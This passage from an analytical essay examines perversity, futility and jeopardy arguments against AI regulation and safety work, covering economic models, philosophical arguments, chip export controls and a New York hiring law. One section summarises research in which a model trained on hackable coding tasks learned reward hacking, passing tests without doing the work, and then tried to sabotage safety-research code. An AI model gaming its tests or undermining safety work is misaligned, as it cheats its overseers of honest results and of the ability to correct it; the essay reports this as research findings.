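| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A restriction can make both companies richer because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the revenue, so both do too little. Both would gain from a promise to do more, but once the developer had kept its side, the specialist would do better by breaking the promise. A law makes the promise binding. The levels of 0.5 and 1 are what the two would choose if they were a single company. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies openly ask for regulation.

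The offset ratio is also undefined for the floor of 0.40, because the product was already safer than the law required, so all of the harm comes from the reaction.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The harmful range is narrower when the developer's share is small. If the developer gets a fifth of the revenue, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.50. They also solved 49,686 versions of a richer game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Again, the floors that backfired were slightly below the unregulated level of safety and applied mainly to the specialist.

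After the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026) blurred this point by describing the danger as regulation that is poorly targeted or too lenient. In the model, a rule generally has to be both to reduce safety. A demanding floor on the specialist alone still raises safety, though it is hard on the specialist, and a floor of 0.5 on the developer alone raises safety to 0.75. The model therefore doesn't count against rules like those Amodei has proposed for companies that build frontier models. If anything, it supports including those companies when governments regulate hospitals or banks that use AI.

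The result also comes from a model. Laufer and colleagues did not observe any developer cutting its safety work after a law came into force. In the model, the developer already invests in safety before regulation because customers pay for it. The effect disappears if real developers do so little that they have nothing to cut. Laufer is more cautious in Fast Company Middle East, writing that a developer "may do less itself" when it expects the downstream company to make up the difference, and that the product "could" end up no safer overall.

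The effect is also likely to be smaller in practice because a general-purpose model has customers in many industries, and a safety floor usually covers only one of them. A developer that neglected safety because medical software companies had to make up the difference would also be selling a worse model to its other customers. The effect should be strongest where one regulated industry provides most of a developer's revenue, or where a single weak rule covers all of its customers.

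## Perversity: the claim that AI safety work itself increases the danger

A more sweeping objection to AI safety work is that its success is itself dangerous. Redrafting can fix a safety rule aimed at the wrong company, but it would not answer this objection. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne assume that AI threatens humanity's existence and argue that, on certain further assumptions, measures to prevent AI accidents make the eventual disaster worse. They offer this argument as a puzzle as much as a recommendation. Its reasoning looks sound but its conclusion looks absurd, so anyone who rejects it should be able to say which step is wrong.

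### The doomed climber

A climber is four feet up a cliff, and you are certain she will fall before she reaches the top. She asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will get her high enough that falling would kill her instead of breaking a few bones, so you should not give it to her.

Cappelen and colleagues think AI safety has the same structure, which they set out in four premises:

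1. Certain failure: an AI safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. Getting worse: a first failure by a more powerful AI can be expected to leave the world worse off.
3. Comparison: you should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide safety measures than if you don't.
4. Common decency: if you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

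If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measures. The second and third are about what to expect on average, so escaping one late failure by luck would not refute them.

The argument covers only safety measures that let AI become more powerful before it fails. It doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to a more dangerous scalpel. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, objected that the argument overlooks a pause, which many of the most worried people want. The third premise therefore needs checking for each measure. It is plausible for methods that make a model dependable enough to sell, but false for a pause that holds, because that would keep AI from becoming more powerful.

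### Three replies and their answers

Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues point out that having fewer accidents would not be enough, because the later the first one comes, the more powerful the AI will be. They also doubt that safety can keep up. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible regulators, programmers or off-switches, which limits how reliable it can be (they call this bottlenecking). Near-perfect safety also takes very fine control, and each step towards it is harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision (the perfection barrier). Even if AI strengthened our protection as fast as it strengthened the threat, the balance between the two would still fluctuate, and later fluctuations would do more harm (equilibrium fluctuation).

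Mitigation means accepting that AI will fail and trying to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation runs into the same three problems. They add that it can change when failures happen, and that even making the date less predictable raises the expected damage if damage rises more and more steeply over time. Suppose the damage equals the square of the year in which AI fails. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. An even chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date, but the expected damage is (1 + 81)/2 = 41.

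They do not show that mitigation would spread the dates out in this way. They also concede a lot by saying that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because handles make a fall both less likely and less severe. Restricting what an AI system can reach on a company's network, for example, works like a handle because it prevents some accidents and limits the damage from others.

Holists reply that the first failure is the wrong thing to look at. People might learn from it, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a terrible end. Cappelen and colleagues give holists a good example. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but you should obviously still save it.

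They answer the hope that we will learn by arguing that if the reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for every later climb too. They find the hope that the benefits will outweigh the harm too speculative to gamble on. On the village, they reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is inevitable, and that losing the village might lead the town to improve its defences.

### If failure is likely but not certain

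That last answer is consistent with the first premise, because someone can be certain of an accident that kills 10,000 people but unsure about one that kills everybody. But it means the harm from a late failure depends on probabilities, and the argument works only if they are high.

Suppose that without safety work AI will certainly fail early, causing a loss of 10, and that no later failure will follow. With safety work it avoids the early failure but may fail later, causing a loss of 100. If the later failure is certain, safety work raises the loss from 10 to 100. If its probability is p, the expected loss is 100p, so safety work reduces the expected loss if p is below 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, it halves the expected loss.

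The break-even probability is the damage from an early failure divided by the damage from a late one. If a late failure would do 10,000 units of damage, p has to be below 0.1 per cent. Because the damage may have no upper limit, Cappelen and colleagues can accept that failure is uncertain and still say that safety work will not reach the required reliability. But most people would set a limit at or near human extinction, and once AI is powerful enough to cause that, helping it "higher" does no further harm.

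The example so far also assumes that an early failure ends the climb. If developers instead fix the fault and carry on, a late failure can still follow, with probability r. The expected loss without safety work is then 10 + 100r, and safety work does harm only if

100p > 10 + 100r,

which means that p must exceed r by more than 10 percentage points. In other words, the early accident has to make the later catastrophe more than 10 points less likely. If it changes nothing, safety work that prevents it is worth having even when the later catastrophe is certain, just as it was worth saving the village.

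The perversity claim still holds as a warning about safety measures that only postpone trouble. A method that stops today's models from misbehaving but would fail on much stronger ones may do harm if people rely on it to build the stronger ones. They would not discover this problem by counting the accidents the method has prevented so far.

Two of the three philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, do not treat doom as certain. *AI Survival Stories*, which they wrote with Simon Goldstein, describes four ways humanity could survive: research stalls, the world bans dangerous AI, powerful AI's goals do not lead it to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. When a critic defended the third possibility, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they had only argued for giving it a lower probability and had not claimed to prove that alignment would fail.

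### Small accidents as warnings

The same article suggests that a serious early accident might make a later one less likely by frightening people into banning more powerful AI. Preventing accidents may therefore also prevent the ban.

In their published reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred find this plausible but raise several difficulties. They doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never pass and might not be needed. The accident would also have to be the right size, since companies could dismiss a small one as a glitch and a huge one might come too late. They think the biggest problem is that there may be no warning at all. A system with bad aims could behave well until it was strong enough to win, so tolerating small accidents would gain nothing in that case.

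Cappelen and colleagues answer that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense. They want people to be ready to push for a ban when an accident happens. This is sensible and removes most of the conflict with safety work, because the same people can try to prevent accidents and prepare to use the ones they fail to prevent. Some conflict remains if both jobs draw money and staff from the same small pool.

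Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. For the same reason as before, they suggest that policies that reduce the harm to these workers might be counterproductive. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that using this anger would work, since labour unrest has usually delayed the adoption of machines rather than stopped it.

### Safety methods that make AI more useful

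Another argument is that safety research makes AI more useful, so companies build dangerous systems sooner. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on it, and Sterri and Skjelbred note that it has arguably been crucial to the commercial success of AI. Customers want a model that does what they ask, which is also a large part of what alignment researchers want.

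This overlap is hard to avoid. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), aims to reduce the performance lost to safer designs and, ideally, to find some that improve both safety and performance. Companies will adopt such designs willingly, which is a good reason to look for them, but these designs are also the most likely to speed up the industry.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training from human feedback, replied to this criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the effect on the pace of AI had been small, because simpler methods such as imitating good examples worked nearly as well at the time, and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued, in a way similar to the hardware overhang argument, that withholding the method would have led people to underestimate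 what AI could do and made progress more abrupt when somebody finally used it.

Neither side has measured the acceleration, but a model can show how large it would have to be for safety work to increase the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36, so eight months of research halve it. A new method that halved the danger would therefore roughly break even if it brought dangerous AI forward by eight months. If it brought dangerous AI forward by two months, the offset ratio would be well below 1. Gan fitted the rate of learning to an illustrative forecast, so the eight-month figure is only as reliable as that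 forecast. If safety research is progressing more slowly, each lost month matters less, and the method could bring dangerous AI forward by more than eight months before it increased the danger overall.

Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the basic issue is how much power advanced AI confers on itself or its users. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage on the orders of a doomsday cult. If Nielsen is right, methods that only make AI obedient remove less of the danger than their inventors suppose, so a smaller acceleration of AI development is enough to cancel their benefit. This argument applies less to methods that make a model refuse dangerous requests, provided that users cannot disable the refusals.

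### Risk compensation in a single laboratory

Developers might also respond to a safer method by taking more risks, as drivers may when their cars become safer. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, shows how a safer method can backfire in this way even without competition.

Suppose outside researchers do an amount S of safety work, and a laboratory then chooses how capable a system to deploy. Call the capability C, measured by how much the laboratory values it. Humanity survives with probability e^(−C/S), so more capability is more dangerous and more safety work is protective. The laboratory's payoff is C + k if all goes well and 0 after a catastrophe, where k is the value it places on life without AI. It therefore chooses C to maximise

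e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

One more unit of C raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by 1/S. The laboratory does best when these proportions are equal, which gives C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. The table uses k = 1. Its last column also caps capability at 3, beyond which the laboratory would gain nothing even if safety were no concern.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
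|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

In the first row, AI is so dangerous that the laboratory deploys nothing, and everyone survives. Safety work makes deployment worthwhile, which introduces the risk. Trammell compares this with flying. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer aircraft would crash. Once flying was common, further safety work reduced crashes, because pilots had little to gain from extra recklessness. The last column follows the same pattern.

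A developer will thus more than offset a safety gain only if it prefers life without AI to a catastrophe and is holding back a great deal because of the danger. A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone was holding back much. If developers are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't make them go faster, so it reduces the danger. Trammell agreed that this was probably true at the time but thought it could change once systems offered huge benefits along with large risks. The commenter also noted that much safety work helps people agree on how dangerous a system is, which makes the most optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone.

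### Risk compensation in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to trade gains in safety for speed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to use a powerful technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

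In one of their examples, the rivals are only mildly hostile, meaning that losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. One state starts ahead, and each use of its weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. The table varies the risk of the most powerful versions. The last column is calculated from the model's equations with the example's settings, assuming that the rivals settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour open to them.

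| Risk per use, most powerful version | What the rivals do | Chance the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version; both use the most powerful if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both use the most powerful version from the start | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 5% | The same | 5% |

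Cutting the risk of the powerful version from 25 to 16 per cent makes a disaster about four times as likely. Safer technology lowers overall safety when rivals have been avoiding their most powerful version because of its danger, and the improvement is large enough to make them use it but too small to make up for that use. Once they are already using it, every further improvement helps. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk when the rivals are very hostile, since they will be using the dangerous version anyway. (Hostility itself never makes the race safer.)

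Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, present a related model in which developers can trade safety for performance more smoothly. Competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, which is futility in Hirschman's terms. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, explains that risk increases only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The group calls these assumptions restrictive and considers an increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. It also finds that safety improvements always help when developers are already at the limit of what they can build.

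In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' latest moves. The experiment did not test what happens when technology becomes safer. But if real developers behave like these players, those who are behind probably show little restraint already, which leaves less for safety research to undo.

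Gan's model gives the most useful figures for several companies racing under present conditions. Three companies begin with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive and the companies do not react, the chance falls to 63 per cent. In the model, however, they react by raising the share of their computing power used to make AI more capable from 50 to 61 per cent, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain, an offset ratio of about 0.3. These are not forecasts, because the starting risk is an assumption and Gan chose the strength of competition to produce the assumed speed. But they show that safety research can keep most of its benefit even when companies race hard for a large prize. A common limit on research speed would reduce the chance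 of catastrophe much further, to about 6 per cent in the same scenario.

### A prohibition that failed in training

In a November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic measured one safety instruction going wrong. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a training task without doing the task, for example by making a program report that it has passed its tests when it hasn't.

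The researchers took a model that had not yet had its final training, gave it documents describing such tricks, and trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's systems that they knew a model could cheat on. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it kept misbehaving on longer tasks with tools.

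They then varied the instructions the model received during training. When the prompt forbade cheating, the model learned to cheat anyway, because cheating still earned the reward, and it also developed the wider misbehaviour. When they added one line saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. According to the researchers, a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules, while a model with permission to cheat learns only a trick for passing tests.

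The result is evidence against the assumption that stricter instructions are always safer. It gives little support to the view that safety training is harmful in general, because the problem came from forbidding cheating in words while rewarding it in practice. Preventing the cheating also stopped the wider misbehaviour, as did more varied safety training. Anthropic has since used the permissive wording in training its Claude models, in case its engineers miss some ways of cheating.

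## Futility: the claim that AI cannot be slowed or governed

The futility objection to restraining AI often comes as a slogan, "it can't be stopped". The slogan covers at least four claims, and each needs something different to be true:

- *More powerful AI is inevitable.* No law, treaty, shortage or change of mind that could realistically happen would prevent it.
- *Rivals will continue regardless.* They have the chips, money and skill to carry on alone, and their decisions don't depend on what anyone else does.
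- *Nobody can recall a released model.* People outside the developer's control hold working copies. For this to make new rules pointless, the models already in circulation also have to be the dangerous ones.
- *Firms will evade or ignore the rules.* They are unlikely to get caught, or the penalty is smaller than what they gain.

The inevitability claim sounds the strongest, but it leaves open when the technology will arrive. Delaying an unavoidable technology by five years could still be very valuable if people used the time well.

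The claim about recall is the easiest to check, because it depends on how a company releases its model. Some companies publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can keep using them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that China's rules for AI services give its government no power over copies held abroad. Published models can also improve after release. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that versions adapted by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the official release of the same size.

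A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it at any time. Anthropic did this when the US government demanded a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The futility claim therefore holds only for models whose weights have been published. Even then, it is a reason to decide carefully before release, because nobody can reverse the decision.

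### Inevitability in the Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages of their testimony by theme. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI has tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it are serving American values.

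William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", because anyone could read the algorithms and send the software anywhere in the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Leach infers that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, shares this belief, because Altman spoke as if the only choices were to release AI gradually or to build something very powerful in secret, leaving out the option of not building it.

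The futility claim most clearly affected a proposed remedy when the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of those experts, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the same hearing. Industry witnesses preferred narrower measures. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

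Leach concludes that belief in inevitability kept the senators from considering laws that would slow AI or limit its developers' power. The quotations show that the belief was present, but they are weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Leach does not count how often each idea appeared, and a senator might dismiss a pause because he expects it to lack the votes. Blumenthal's own reason was that AI resembled a gold rush with few law enforcers, which is an argument for more enforcement. He and Altman both thought that law could govern AI. Altman suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing, and later in 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of powerful models to have a licence.

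Dally's argument also leaves out hardware. Software can be sent over the internet, but the chips that train the largest models have to be shipped, and Dally's employer sells most of them.

Leach also notices a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable, but also as fragile enough that heavy regulation would make it stagnate. A witness can avoid this contradiction by saying that the world will get AI in any case but America might lose its lead. That claim needs evidence about what America's rivals can do.

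### How "small" becomes "futile"

Critics who call AI rules futile may only mean that the effect is small relative to the problem, but a small effect can still be valuable. Sunstein gives the example of an anti-smoking measure that looks negligible but is worth about $10 billion a year. In another of his examples, an initiative prevents 100 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions, which is a tiny part of the world's total but worth $5 billion at $50 a ton. The decision to adopt either measure should depend on its benefits and costs, not on how much of the problem would remain.

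AI raises a difficulty that smoking does not. A smoker who quits benefits even if others keep smoking, but a single dangerous AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, restraining most developers could achieve very little.

Whether a rule that stops only some AI developers is futile depends on how dangerous each remaining developer is. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If a rule stops five of them and the others do not react, the risk falls to about 23 per cent, a large reduction even though the rule misses half the developers. But if each developer has a 90 per cent chance, stopping five leaves the risk above 99.99 per cent, and the rule is futile.

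Someone who calls partial restraint useless because "it only takes one" is assuming that each unrestrained AI project is very likely to cause disaster. It would be odd for someone who believes that to be relaxed about AI in general.

### A law that employers could define themselves out of

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented example of an AI rule that most companies appear to have ignored. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8.

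A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for employers' audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers could confirm 18 audits and 13 notices. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

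Nobody outside the other companies could tell whether they had broken the law, so Wright and colleagues do not say that they did. An employer might not use such a tool, might have sent its notices by email, or might have decided that the law did not apply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself which it has. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit does not show whether an employer complied.

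Twenty-six employers replied when asked directly, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law had changed that employer's behavior, but anyone judging the law by the number of published audits would count this case as a failure.

Employers also had a reason to keep unfavourable audits private. The city's law sets no limit on bias, but an audit showing a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were above 0.8.

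Compliance did not clearly improve over time. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of more than a year that had found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

Part of the explanation is that the city barely enforced the law. It waited for complaints, and 75 per cent of the test calls that state auditors made to its hotline never reached the right department. City officials found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. The law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that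 by November 2026 the department responsible had more money, more staff and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement.

The law's first two years are therefore good evidence for futility, of the kind where the direct benefit D is close to zero and reactions have little to cancel. But the faults have ordinary causes, and none comes from AI being ungovernable. The city can repair a hotline fairly cheaply. It would have to rewrite its rules to stop employers from deciding for themselves whether the law applies to them. Even full compliance would only produce disclosure, because the law doesn't forbid biased tools. A legislator could avoid most of these faults by defining the covered tools by what they do and requiring employers to file every audit in one public register.

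### Have chip controls slowed China?

Export controls on AI chips are a harder test, because the American government wants to slow a powerful rival that is trying to go faster. The US introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. Since then it has both loosened and tightened them. A rule of January 2026 replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for Chinese buyers of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. In November 2026 another rule targeted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in third countries, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

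The latest news suggests that US chip controls do slow Chinese developers. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and to return to its earlier pace only in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) write in *Jensen Huang is back* that both companies have warned they may cut their expansion plans. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could trail their competitors by up to nine months.

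Some of this is a forecast, and a company may prefer to blame Washington for delays it caused itself. The chip rules may also not be the only cause, because American developers are trying to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. But distillation weakens the claim that rivals will continue even if the Americans slow down, since a developer that learns from American models would then have less to learn from.

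Other evidence, however, suggests that the controls spurred substitutes. Jin and colleagues tracked how often developers copied public software projects related to language models, usually to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also gave relatively more attention to methods that need less computing power.

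The rise is modest, at about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. The researchers describe it as an association. China was already promoting open-source software before the controls, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

A 2025 Brookings article, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites alongside more favourable assessments, went further and suggested that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by teaching engineers to do more with less. That is true only if the gain in efficiency outweighs the loss of chips. If controls leave a developer with a quarter of the chips it would have bought, and its engineers double what each chip can do, it still has only half the computing power it would have had. Its rivals can also copy any method it publishes and run it on more chips.

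Chinese manufacturers cannot yet fill the gap. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese firms such as Huawei at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, and projects that this share will fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. Chinese capacity could still grow over those two years if Nvidia's grows by a factor of more than 2.4.

Smuggling is a more immediate problem for the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. This is possible, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), because the controls depend on somebody being able to check where a chip goes after its sale and who uses it over the internet, but provide no way to do so.

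Calculating an offset ratio from the smuggling estimate requires knowing how much computing power China would have bought without the controls. If it would have bought 10 gigawatts more than it could buy legally, smuggling 1.5 gigawatts cancels 15 per cent of the controls' effect, but if it would have bought only 2 gigawatts more, the same smuggling cancels 75 per cent. Nobody has published a reliable figure, but Tencent and Alibaba would have little reason to complain of a shortage if the controls were having no effect.

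The evidence so far fits an offset ratio below 1, at least in the short run, but the ratio may well rise. Scarcity gives Beijing a stronger reason to develop its own chips, as experts said in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), and export controls have seldom kept a technology from spreading eventually. A policy meant to deny China advanced AI permanently would probably be futile, but one meant to gain a year or two may succeed if the US keeps enforcing it. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, Rhodium Group expects an outcome between strict enforcement and bargaining the controls away. That outcome may delay China least, because Chinese firms would have both a reason to build substitutes and a supply of American chips in the meantime.

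Supporting the controls is also hard to reconcile with opposing an American slowdown on the ground that China's progress doesn't depend on American choices. If denying chips to China can set its developers back by months, its progress does depend on those choices to some extent.

### Two cases of restraint

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, including some that could have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics. They had no legal power to enforce this, but researchers seem to have complied. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with rules requiring stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, when the dangers looked smaller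 than feared.

The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is a good counterexample to the idea that scientists always do whatever they are able to do. But it is a poor precedent for stopping a technology, because the halt lasted only months and genetic engineering went ahead. The researchers were also few, knew one another, and mostly depended on public grants. A biologist who paused in 1974 gave up some time and perhaps a publication, while an AI company that stopped training new models could lose its investors.

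Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in the size of the stakes. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. Treaties, inspections, alliances and pressure on suppliers helped limit their spread. South Africa built several bombs and then dismantled them. But India, Pakistan and North Korea tested weapons despite efforts to prevent it, and the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads while urging other countries to have none.

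Nuclear inspectors had an advantage because bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly hard to hide. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, has called the American chip controls the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime. The comparison works for chips, which few factories can make, but not for trained models, which fit on a few disks and can earn their owners money. Restraint in AI is therefore most likely to work before and during training, because inspectors can't count the copies of a model once its weights have been published.

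### When the belief makes itself true

If enough people believe that nobody can slow AI, they may not try, and then nobody will. The mechanism is easy to show with numbers. Suppose several companies could agree to go more slowly. Each values a joint slowdown at 10, compared with 0 for carrying on as before, but a company that slows down alone loses 5. If it gives probability p to the others joining, slowing down is worth

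10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5,

which is positive when p is above one third. Companies that put the chance at 20 per cent will all race, and their pessimism will look justified. If the same companies put it at 50 per cent, they will all slow down.

This only works if a company prefers the joint slowdown to racing ahead while the others wait. Suppose racing ahead is worth 12. Racing then has an expected value of 12p, which is greater than the 15p − 5 from slowing down for every possible p, so the company races whatever it believes about the others. In that case, the companies need a rule with penalties that make racing ahead less attractive, and a way to detect anyone who breaks it.

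So it matters which of these situations the AI companies are in, and their public statements offer some evidence. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. When Amodei called for developers to slow their advances that September, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the idea.

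This weakens some forms of the futility claim. In 2023 a senator could reasonably assume that the companies would fight any attempt to slow them down, but that assumption is less reasonable now. Each laboratory also has grounds to raise its estimate of p for its American competitors. If Leach is right that industry witnesses helped persuade senators that AI was inevitable, the industry's leaders may be able to help persuade them that it isn't.

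But the support is for a joint slowdown, which companies would also favor if they planned to keep racing until a rule bound their competitors. An executive loses little by endorsing such a rule while it is unlikely to pass. The signatures are not evidence of what Chinese developers would do, and most of the signatories cannot decide how fast their own employers move. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible. It would be stronger evidence if a laboratory delayed a valuable model on the condition that others do the same, or let outsiders check how it uses its chips.

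The letter's request for tools may therefore matter more than the number of people who signed it. A laboratory that can't see what its rivals are doing has to guess p, and it has good reason to guess low. Smugglers have already exploited the lack of a reliable way to track chips after they are sold, and a company that wanted to cheat on a slowdown could do the same.

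## Jeopardy: the claim that AI rules sacrifice something more valuable

A rule that governments can enforce may still do more harm than good because it damages other things people value (the C in D(1 − k) − C). Critics of AI rules most often expect harm to innovation, national security, liberty or people whom better technology would have saved.

### The case for doing less

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes the general case in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). In Dickinson's account, people respond to each new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation. The Catholic Church at first called printing a "divine art" and later feared it.

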